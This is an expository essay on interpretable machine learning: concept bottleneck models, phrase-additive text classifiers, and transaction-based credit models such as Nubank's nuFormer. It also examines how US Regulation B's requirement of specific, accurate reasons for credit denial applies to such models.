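Sometimes a direction corresponds to a quantity that anyone can measure without the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the company Prima Mente, gives an example. Prima Mente's model Pleiades computes embeddings of the short pieces of DNA that circulate in blood. A second network combines the embeddings of a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person has Alzheimer's disease. This second network was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

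Simple classifiers could use the embeddings to accurately predict a DNA fragment's length and its methylation, a chemical marking that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Because the embeddings contained both, this didn't show which one the Alzheimer's classifier used. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and used gradients to trace the classifier's predictions back to the directions the autoencoder found. Nine directions accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

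The researchers then tried to predict the disease without Pleiades, from fragment length alone. They calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they kept the 11 that were selected most consistently when they resampled the training data, and combined them in a logistic regression. They tested the regression on 25 people from a different study.

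| Variables | AUC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length predicted the disease better than chance, and the other two variables showed almost no signal on their own. But with 25 people, the intervals are so wide that even the ranking is uncertain. The combined model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51, which suggests that it doesn't detect diseases of the nervous system in general.

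This test does not assume that the autoencoder's directions were real or well named. If they had been meaningless, fragment length would probably have failed on the new patients. The test supports fragment length as a predictor, but the claim that it explains any particular prediction by Pleiades rests on the gradients alone. Testing that claim would require changing the nine directions, or the fragment lengths themselves, and rerunning the classifier. Goodfire also cautions that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. The explanation would then be true of the model but of no use to a doctor.

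## Building the model from named parts: text classifiers and concept bottlenecks

The fragment-length model for Alzheimer's disease needs no separate explanation because it is a logistic regression on 11 measurable quantities. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build such models from the start when a wrong decision can seriously harm someone.

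An explanation of a black box is usually a second model. Unless it matches the original everywhere, which would make the original unnecessary, it is wrong for some people, and they can't tell who they are. It may also rely on different inputs from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler model could fit well even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

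This argument works best against surrogates. A counterfactual such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a model without reproducing it. Rudin considers counterfactuals insufficient too, partly because the smallest change that matters differs from person to person.

Another argument for simple models is that they often predict as well as complex ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules found by the CORELS algorithm were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Forms for simple models are also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

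Rudin proposes that this is because many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same data, and a large, varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. This explanation is a conjecture, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computation. The claim about accuracy also applies mainly to data that already consists of meaningful variables. Developers turn to embeddings because sentences, photographs and lists of payments don't come in that form. Some designs keep the learned network but restrict what it can pass on to the decision.

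### Adding up phrases

Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, apply this idea to text. Their method splits a text into single words and short runs of consecutive words. A language model embeds each of these phrases separately, without the rest of the text. The method then adds up the embeddings, and a linear layer turns the sum into a score:

score = b + w · (φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + …) = b + w · φ(x₁) + w · φ(x₂) + …

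Here φ(x₁) is the embedding of the first phrase, w holds the learned weights and b is a constant. Because the layer is linear, the score splits exactly into one contribution per phrase. The phrase contributions stay the same when the embedding is rotated, unlike the contributions of single coordinates.

If single words and pairs of words both count as phrases, the text "not good" has three. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is zero.

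| Phrase | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| not | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| good | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| not good | (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 |
| Sum | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 |

A logistic function turns −1.5 into an 18% probability that the text is positive. With single words only, the score would be 1 and the probability 73%, so the pair "not good" corrects a mistake. The contributions are exact for phrases but not for words, because deleting "not" also removes "not good". The score then rises by 3, although "not" alone contributed only −0.5.

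A conventional model of this kind learns a separate weight for every phrase, which is hard when most phrases are rare. In one set of film reviews, 93% of three-word phrases occurred only once. Emb-GAM learns one weight per coordinate of the embedding, so it can score phrases that were not in the training data. After training on single words and word pairs, it scored three-word phrases such as "not very amusing", and these scores correlated strongly with human ratings. Developers can store all the scores in a dictionary, where an auditor can look up or change any entry.

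Singh and Gao compared the method with simple models and with BERT, a language model that processes the whole text.

| Method | Financial news | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film reviews (SST2) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple model | 85.0% | 78.7% | 83.4% | 89.2% |
| Emb-GAM, single words | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Emb-GAM, longer phrases | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
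| BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Emb-GAM clearly beat the simple models on three of the four datasets and trailed BERT by four to six percentage points on all four. Its advantage depended on embeddings from a version of BERT already trained on the same task. With the general version of BERT, Emb-GAM was slightly worse than the best simple model on three datasets and much worse on tweets, at 67.1%. The dictionary therefore shows how much each phrase contributes to the score, but the reasons for those contributions remain inside BERT. This matters little for explaining a single decision, because the score depends only on the contributions.

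The method loses context beyond the phrase. "Profit rose while costs fell" and "costs rose while profit fell" contain the same words, so a model of single words gives them the same score. Pairs of adjacent words can distinguish them, but in "profit, unlike costs, rose" no such pair contains both "profit" and "rose". Longer phrases help, but they make the list of reasons longer and add more overlap. Like NeurCAM, Emb-GAM misses irony.

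Singh and Gao also tried using Emb-GAM for the texts it classifies with high confidence and BERT for the rest. When Emb-GAM handled half of the texts, accuracy was only about half a percentage point below BERT's on average. But the uncertain cases go to BERT and so get no exact explanation. In lending, those would be the applicants close to the cut-off, who have the most reason to dispute the result.

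### Deciding from named concepts

For an image, a better unit than the pixel is an attribute such as "black wing" or "bone spur". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a first network g predicts a list of such concepts and a second network f computes the output from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

People choose the concepts and label them in the training data, whereas they name a sparse autoencoder's directions after training. In the knee task, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 based on ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the bird task, it picked one of 200 species based on 112 attributes.

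The two networks can learn in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from g's predictions after g is finished. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts,

where a small λ lets the model sacrifice accurate concepts for a more accurate output.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
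|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays. With sequential training, about a quarter of the X-rays was enough to match the model without concepts. On birds, concepts lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But they helped when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The model without concepts then misidentified 63% of the birds, while the models with concepts misidentified 48% to 50%.

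The main attraction of concept bottleneck models is that a person can correct a concept and see the output change. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that one value and the model updates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, accuracy didn't improve much until several groups of attributes were corrected. The bird result is also optimistic, because every bird of a species had the same recorded attributes, so each correction revealed something about the species.

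Correcting the predicted concepts worked best after independent training. In one jointly trained knee model with λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a radiologist might, slightly increased the error.

### When a concept score carries something else

The likely cause is leakage, where a concept score contains information beyond the concept. Suppose a credit model uses one concept, "unstable income", and predicts it as a number between 0 and 1. Half of all applicants have unstable income, and half of applicants will default whether or not their income is unstable.

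| Concept score | Will repay | Will default |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Unstable income | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept is 100% accurate. But the second network can learn that 0.1 and 0.6 go with repayment and 0.4 and 0.9 with default. It then approves an applicant with unstable income who scores 0.6 and refuses one who scores 0.9. Telling the refused applicant that the reason was unstable income would be false, because the decision depends on whatever moved the score from 0.6 to 0.9. If a loan officer confirms the unstable income by setting the score to 1, that erases the hidden signal.

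In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed leakage by training knee models with only one concept at a time and comparing each with a predictor given that concept's true value.

| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
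| True concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model did far better with one predicted concept than the other predictor did with that concept's true value. It did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and the choice of concept hardly mattered. The score labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have carried much of the network's information about the knee in general.

Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both were essentially perfect on the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed perfect on the task, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

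They measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. For each concept, the score is

leakage = I(ĉ, y) ÷ H(y) − I(c, y) ÷ H(y), or zero if this is negative,

where c is the true concept, ĉ the predicted one, y the correct output and H(y) the total uncertainty about y. In the credit example, the true concept reveals nothing about default and the predicted one reveals everything, so leakage is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. On eight datasets, models with higher average leakage tended to suffer more from corrections, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. A companion score measures what the predicted concepts reveal about one another.

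*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage more directly. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then measures how much better the second performs. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their own leakage measure was.

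A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model decides by its concepts either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a leakage of 0.002, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because it predicted the output from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Stopping leakage, or allowing it

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when training put little weight on the concepts and when the concept scores could hold more detail than the yes-or-no labels. Missing concepts also increased leakage in 14 of their 15 comparisons. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts covers this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in a score such as "tumour grade".

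A second network that was too simple for the task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. Developers often use a linear layer there to make the decision easy to read, but if the real relationship is more complicated, the concept scores can encode that complexity in a form nobody can read.

Some newer designs give each concept a whole embedding instead of one number. This improves accuracy, but the concepts may have very little effect on the model's predictions. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore warns that these models may be less interpretable than the original design.

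The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the decision. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found almost no leakage in three models that do this. It also compared their accuracy with that of three models that use graded scores or embeddings.

| Images | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded scores or embeddings | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
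| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On birds, rounding the scores did not reduce accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes, and even a predictor given the true parts reached only about 12% accuracy. The models with graded scores or embeddings reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must have come from something other than the parts they listed. The list was at least 98% accurate, so a reader who saw only the list would have no reason to suspect this.

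Rounding doesn't ensure that the concepts come from the right evidence. Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on synthetic images with one attribute changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which suggests that they had memorised the usual attributes of each species. If a model outputs "red wing" because it has in effect already recognised the species, the red wing is a poor explanation of how it identified the bird.

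*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In one experiment, a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, while a leak-free model with the same named concepts identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Training added a penalty for errors made when all the concepts had their true values. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved the output despite the leakage.

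The model also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the leak-free model, close to the 4.5 that matched between two leak-free models with different random starts. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 26-point gap in accuracy shows that the unnamed values often decided the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good argument for choosing the less accurate model when the outputs of both can be explained only in part. That is reasonable for a birdwatcher, who mainly wants the right species, but less convincing for a lender that has to state the main reasons for a refusal, because the unnamed values may be among them.

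### Scores that can only move one way

In credit scoring, the inputs often have names already, and a developer can restrict the model's shape instead. Under a monotone constraint, raising a given input can never raise the score, or can never lower it, whatever the values of the other inputs. Rudin counts this as a light form of interpretability. The constraint requires inputs with a known meaning, so a developer can't apply it to the coordinates of an embedding.

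In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues study NeuroDecision, a neural network with such constraints. An input can affect the score along many paths through a network, and NeuroDecision constrains the combined effect of those paths to the direction that analysts found in the data beforehand. For subprime car loans, an unconstrained network with the same inputs gave people higher scores the more money they had past due, which McBurnett and colleagues attribute to overlap between the inputs. An accurate explanation of that effect could still have been terrible advice for borrowers.

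The constraint fixes the direction of each effect but not its size. Suppose a score is 10 minus the product of the number of late payments and the debt in thousands. Someone with two late payments and a debt of 3,000 scores 4. Removing either the late payments or the debt would restore all 6 lost points, so the constraint doesn't determine how to divide the loss between them. The constraint can also be wrong for an input whose best value is in the middle, which might be true of the number of credit cards.

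All six authors work for Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision. They chose the examples and the competing models, so their evidence that the constraint prevents absurd effects is stronger than their evidence that it does not reduce accuracy.

### The cost in accuracy

NeuroDecision ranked borrowers on European personal loans almost as well as XGBoost, an unconstrained model built from decision trees. Their Gini coefficients were 0.421 and 0.424, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. But NeuroDecision used 30 variables and XGBoost used 80, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. McBurnett and colleagues also report that, every time they checked, unconstrained networks did better than constrained ones on the data used to build them and worse on later data.

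A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO produced a similar result. It asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin was on a team that won a prize for submitting an additive model instead, and she reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on that data. Both results come from people with a stake in the answer. Both also rely on predefined variables, so they can't show what a lender gives up by not using raw transactions, where an embedding may find patterns that no existing variable records.

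For text and images, how much accuracy is lost depends on how much of the relevant information the named parts can express. The loss was four to six percentage points for phrases, zero for knee X-rays with ten medical concepts, and at least 67 points for PartImageNet with yes-or-no parts. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking this before building the model, by training several predictors on the true concepts. If even the most flexible one predicts poorly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and a concept bottleneck will either be inaccurate or leak information.

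Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even this would be useful, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies widely, and the report would give a figure for the model in question in place of a general belief about the trade-off.

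## A lender that reads raw transactions, and the US rule on reasons for denial

Nubank's credit model nuFormer includes the transaction model that turns a customer's purchase history into an embedding. Braithwaite and colleagues compared nuFormer with Nubank's existing model, a collection of decision trees that used 291 named variables. Some of these variables, such as average spending over a given period, summarise transactions. Others, such as credit bureau scores, come from elsewhere. nuFormer combines these variables with the raw transactions, and its AUC was 1.25% higher.

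The 1.25% is a relative gain, and the paper does not give the AUC itself. If the old model had an AUC of 0.80, nuFormer's would be 0.81. It would then rank one more pair correctly out of every hundred pairs of one customer who defaults and one who doesn't. Braithwaite and colleagues describe the 1.25% gain as three times the gain from a typical model launch that matters to the business. It came from data the bank already used, while earlier improvements had come from adding new data.

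The old model is not interpretable in Rudin's sense, because nobody can follow a large collection of trees. But each of its inputs has a name, so 1.25% is roughly what Nubank would give up by returning to inputs a customer could recognise.

### From payments to a credit decision

A transaction's direction, amount range, date and description take up 14 tokens on average, compared with about 55 if the same transaction were written as ordinary text. nuFormer can process up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so the shorter format lets it read about 150 transactions instead of 37. However, this format leaves out the year and replaces each exact amount with one of 21 ranges.

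The larger version of the transaction model produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A second network turns the named variables into another list of numbers. nuFormer places the two lists side by side, and a final network computes the score from both.

All three networks train together. Braithwaite and colleagues also tried training the transaction model first and combining its output with the variables afterwards, but this raised the AUC by only 0.97%. They had expected joint training to do better because the transaction model can then learn what matters in combination with the variables. Joint training also makes decisions harder to explain. A cash advance might lower the score slightly for a customer with a good bureau score and a lot for a customer with a poor one, so nobody can work out its effect from the purchase history alone.

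The training data had 203 million records, each of which described a customer on a particular date and recorded whether that customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later. The bank uses the prediction to judge whether someone would default after an increase in their credit limit. nuFormer now scores every customer in one of Nubank's markets daily, more than 100 million people, taking about five hours on 60 graphics processors.

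Transaction records can change after the bank has used them, for example when a pending payment goes through or the merchant reverses it. Nubank therefore gives the model each transaction as it stood on the date of the score. An explanation has to use the same version of the record, because one based on the updated version would not describe the decision the model made.

### What happens to the named variables

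Because nuFormer learns its own summaries of the transactions, it makes some of the old transaction variables redundant. Braithwaite and colleagues report that removing 90% of these redundant variables does not reduce performance, but they do not say how many of the 291 variables this is.

The bank could easily cite the removed variables as reasons for denial. When "average spending over three months" was an input, for example, the bank could measure its effect on the score and cite it by name. The same information can still affect the score through the tokens, but no input now has that name.

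The remaining named variables still matter a great deal. In a test on 10 million records, a model that used only these variables had an AUC 0.96% below the joint model's, while one that used only transactions was 2.83% below. For customers with no transaction history, the model relies on the named variables alone. A refusal may therefore depend on a bureau record, a set of payments, or both.

Braithwaite and colleagues call the older approach "simple and relatively interpretable", but they do not discuss how to explain nuFormer's decisions. They also describe a similar model, PRAGMA, from the financial company Revolut. It reads app activity, trading and communications as well as transactions. If a lender used such a model for credit, the main reason for a refusal could be something applicants would not expect in a credit file, such as how often they open the app.

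*TREASURE*, by Yeh, Saini and colleagues at Visa (2025), presents a transaction model for detecting abnormal behaviour and improving recommendations, not for deciding who gets credit. A follow-up, *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), includes interpretability among its aims. The earlier model started each merchant's embedding from random numbers. In the newer one, a language model produces the starting embedding from a description of the merchant, so Costco can start close to other wholesale stores. Accuracy in predicting a cardholder's next merchant rose from 7.6% to as much as 9.9%. These starting embeddings may make it easier to see which merchants the model treats as alike, but they don't show which purchases changed a particular decision.

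### What a US lender has to disclose

Braithwaite and colleagues do not name nuFormer's market or describe any lending in the United States, so applying US law to the model is a thought experiment. It is useful because the US rule is unusually detailed about what counts as a reason.

The rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The main federal regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. nuFormer's predictions are directly relevant to decisions about raising credit limits. The lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

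The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes the regulation's requirement that the reasons for denial "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The regulation explicitly rejects two answers: that the decision followed the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. The lender must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

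However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This makes compliance easier for a lender that uses a neural network, because it has to identify the factor but not the direction of its effect. It can also make the notice much less useful, because a customer who reads "supermarket purchases" won't know whether to make more or fewer of them.

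The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Four reasons may cover most of the shortfall on a scorecard with a dozen entries. But when a model uses 150 transactions and a long list of variables, the shortfall may consist of many small effects, none of which stands out as a principal reason.

Appendix C of the regulation contains sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. If a lender's real reason isn't listed, the lender can't tick the closest one instead. For example, a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", according to a copy of the appendix that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026. The broader phrase would mislead an applicant with excellent references from finance companies.

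The rule's wording predates models like nuFormer. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) tells applicants about a system that "assigns a numerical value to the various items of information". This is a scorecard, in which five years at one address might earn 20 points. The interpretation suggests two methods for selecting reasons, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. It allows other methods if they give substantially similar results. nuFormer gives no transaction a fixed number of points, so it is unclear what another method's results would have to resemble.

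US law already has rules for one number that is calculated from a borrower's records and then used in lending decisions, the credit bureau score. When a lender uses a bureau score in refusing credit, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB says that listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. A lender using nuFormer therefore couldn't just copy the bureau's list into its notice, even though bureau scores are among the model's inputs, because the notice has to explain the lender's decision and the list explains only the score.

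The purpose of the notice can help with unclear cases. The CFPB draws on court rulings and a 1976 Senate report to give several aims. Lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. Applicants learn what they could improve and can correct a lender that relied on wrong information.

### The position in December 2026

The CFPB applied these requirements to complex algorithms in a 2022 circular. It said that lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. The CFPB added in a note that explanation methods applied after the decision only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

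In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders with AI models could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were not accurate or specific, as *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a post on the law blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, explains.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau says it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but says it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

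The withdrawal notice makes no specific objection to either circular on credit denials. It does say that many of the withdrawn documents went beyond the law, and a footnote criticises a 2023 opinion about fees for account information. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which counts 67 withdrawn documents, therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the notice does not question the content of any of them.

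The withdrawal did not change the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The official interpretation has no exception for models that are hard to understand. But lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's explicit answer to the argument that a complicated model justifies a vaguer notice.

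Enforcement has changed more. According to the Federal Register notice, the CFPB is limiting its own enforcement to what the law requires. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still act. The court rulings behind the 2022 circular include one against a car dealer and another against the lending arm of General Motors. A lender that sends vague notices is therefore still taking a legal risk, although the CFPB is less likely to pursue it.

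In April 2026 the CFPB (2026) amended other parts of Regulation B. The new rule covers indirect discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, gives 21 July 2026 as the date it took effect and lists no change to adverse action notices.

Regulation B used to recognise claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. It now prohibits a neutral factor only if the lender deliberately designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected trait. This change matters for learned representations because an embedding of someone's purchases could reflect their religion or national origin without anyone intending it. Cooley notes that state laws and the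 Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate impact claims. Plaintiffs are also challenging the rule in court, arguing that the CFPB had no authority to remove disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled to start in September 2026 and last several months.

According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A model that reads raw transactions may receive much of this information without anyone choosing to include it, since rent payments and salaries pass through the accounts it reads.

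### Four candidate reasons

Suppose a US customer asks for a higher credit limit, and a bank refuses because nuFormer's score is too low. The bank is considering four reasons it could give in the notice.

| Reason on the notice | Is it specific? | Did nuFormer score it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your customer segment" | No | No, because nuFormer has no segments |
| "Irregular income", the name of a direction in the embedding | Yes | Open to argument |
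| "Cash advances in the last 90 days" | Yes | It scored the payments it read, but not their total |
| "Average monthly spending", a variable that the bank has removed | Yes | Not as an input |

"Your customer segment" as a reason for denial is close to the answers the regulation explicitly rejects, because the customer learns only that the bank has put them in a category. It would also be untrue of nuFormer, because a cluster the bank found by running k-means on the embeddings afterwards would have had no part in the decision.

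Lawyers could disagree more about a bank that actually decides by cluster, for example by automatically refusing everyone in cluster 3. The interpretation requires a lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial, even if that factor's connection with creditworthiness is puzzling. The bank could therefore argue that "cluster 3" is the correct reason.

But the interpretation's example factors, such as a bankruptcy or the age of a car, are facts about the applicant. A cluster is the bank's summary of such facts, and an applicant can't spot a mistake in it. The better reading is that the notice has to name the facts that put the applicant in the cluster. If a threshold tree assigns applicants to clusters, the conditions on the applicant's path are a natural choice. If the tree only imitates clusters that k-means assigns, some applicants will get a false reason.

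### A name for part of the embedding

"Irregular income" is specific enough, and a customer can understand it. If the bank gets this name from a sparse autoencoder, it has to establish that the name is accurate for this customer and that the score depended on the direction the name describes.

The first point is fairly easy to check. A direction that usually indicates irregular income will also be active for some people with steady salaries. If a customer's account shows the same deposit every month, "irregular income" is false for that customer, even if it fits others well.

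To check the second point, the bank can remove the direction and rerun the final network. Even if this raises the score enough for approval, lawyers could disagree about whether nuFormer "scored" irregular income. On a narrow view, a factor must be an input, and nuFormer received deposits and dates but no entry for irregular income. On a broader view, nuFormer considered irregular income because it inferred the irregularity from the deposits and used it in the score.

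A comparison with a human loan officer favours the broader view. An officer who reads three months of bank statements may refuse a loan because the income is irregular. No line in the statements is labelled "irregular income", but the phrase would accurately describe what the officer found. The comparison is imperfect because the officer can confirm what they were thinking, while the bank has to infer from examples what a direction in a neural network means.

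A more serious problem arises when nobody can name the direction with the largest effect. Suppose that removing an unnamed direction would raise the score by 9 points, removing "irregular income" by 5 and removing "frequent travel" by 3. The interpretation forbids a notice that lists only the two named directions, because it leaves out the most important factor. The bank would have to trace the unnamed direction back to particular payments or find another way to describe it. Otherwise the notice won't comply, even if both named reasons are true.

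### A group of payments

"Cash advances in the last 90 days" is the strongest of the four candidates. The customer can look up the advances, dispute any that the bank recorded wrongly and avoid taking more. The bank can delete the advances from the history and rerun the whole model without interpreting the embedding.

A reason for denial can name a group of payments, even though nuFormer scored payments individually. The interpretation gives "delinquent credit obligations" as a reason that a lender must disclose where it applies, and that is also a group. Listing a dozen cash advances separately would be unhelpful and would take far more than four reasons.

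The exact wording still matters. If the transaction model reads the latest 150 transactions, it covers only about 30 days for someone who makes five payments a day. It would miss a cash advance from two months ago, so "in the last 90 days" would be partly false unless one of the named variables covered that period. "The total amount of your cash advances" would also suggest more precision than the model has, because it reads amounts only as ranges.

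The bank also chooses the boundaries between groups, and this choice can change which reasons count as principal. Suppose the effects of four kinds of payment simply add up.

| Kind of payment | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Late fees | 7 |
| Cash advances | 5 |
| Payday loans | 4 |
| Overdraft charges | 3 |

Late fees are the main reason if the bank lists the four kinds separately. If it combines the last three as "short-term borrowing", that group is the main reason, at 12 points. Both lists are accurate, and a customer could reasonably prefer either.

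A bank could also use the same freedom to hide a reason. Suppose a customer loses 12 points for shopping at 12 stores that mainly serve one immigrant community. If the bank treats each store as a separate factor, each accounts for only one point, and none of them appears on the notice. As one group, they would top the list of reasons and alert the customer to possible discrimination. The interpretation has no rule for forming groups. A bank could limit the problem by fixing its list of groups before it makes any decisions and letting an outside reviewer examine the list.

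### A variable the model no longer uses

"Average monthly spending" may well be a valid reason for denial if it is still one of the model's inputs. A correlation between spending and the score is not enough to make it a valid reason once the bank has removed it from the model, though the bank may be tempted to cite it because it sounds familiar and the bank knows how to calculate it.

Two customers might each spend $1,000 a month, one evenly and the other with $900 going in the two days after payday, followed by cash advances to get through the month. If nuFormer approves the first and refuses the second, average spending can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both. Citing average spending on the second customer's notice would be giving the closest available reason, which Appendix C rules out.

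The bank could reply that the model did, in effect, score average spending. The bank can calculate that average from the amounts nuFormer took as input, and the network may have computed something similar. The LATTE embeddings, for example, held some information about total spending.

Whether this is true depends on the customer, and the bank can test it by raising or lowering all the amounts in the customer's history while leaving the dates and merchants unchanged. The changes have to be large enough to move payments into different ranges, or they will not affect the score. If the score changes a lot, the level of spending is a good candidate for a reason, but if it barely changes, the bank should look for a different one.

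The bank would still need this test if it kept the old variable as an input. The variable and the transactions contain much of the same information, so the network can use either. If the bank changes only the variable, the score may hardly move because the transactions still show the same spending. The bank might then conclude that spending didn't matter and leave a principal reason off the notice. To avoid this, it has to change the variable and the transactions together.

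## How a bank picks the reasons for a denial, and whether they are the true ones

Deleting a group of payments and rerunning the model shows the effect of one candidate reason. A denial notice has room for about four reasons, so a bank with dozens of candidates also needs a rule for ranking them. Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed such a rule in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

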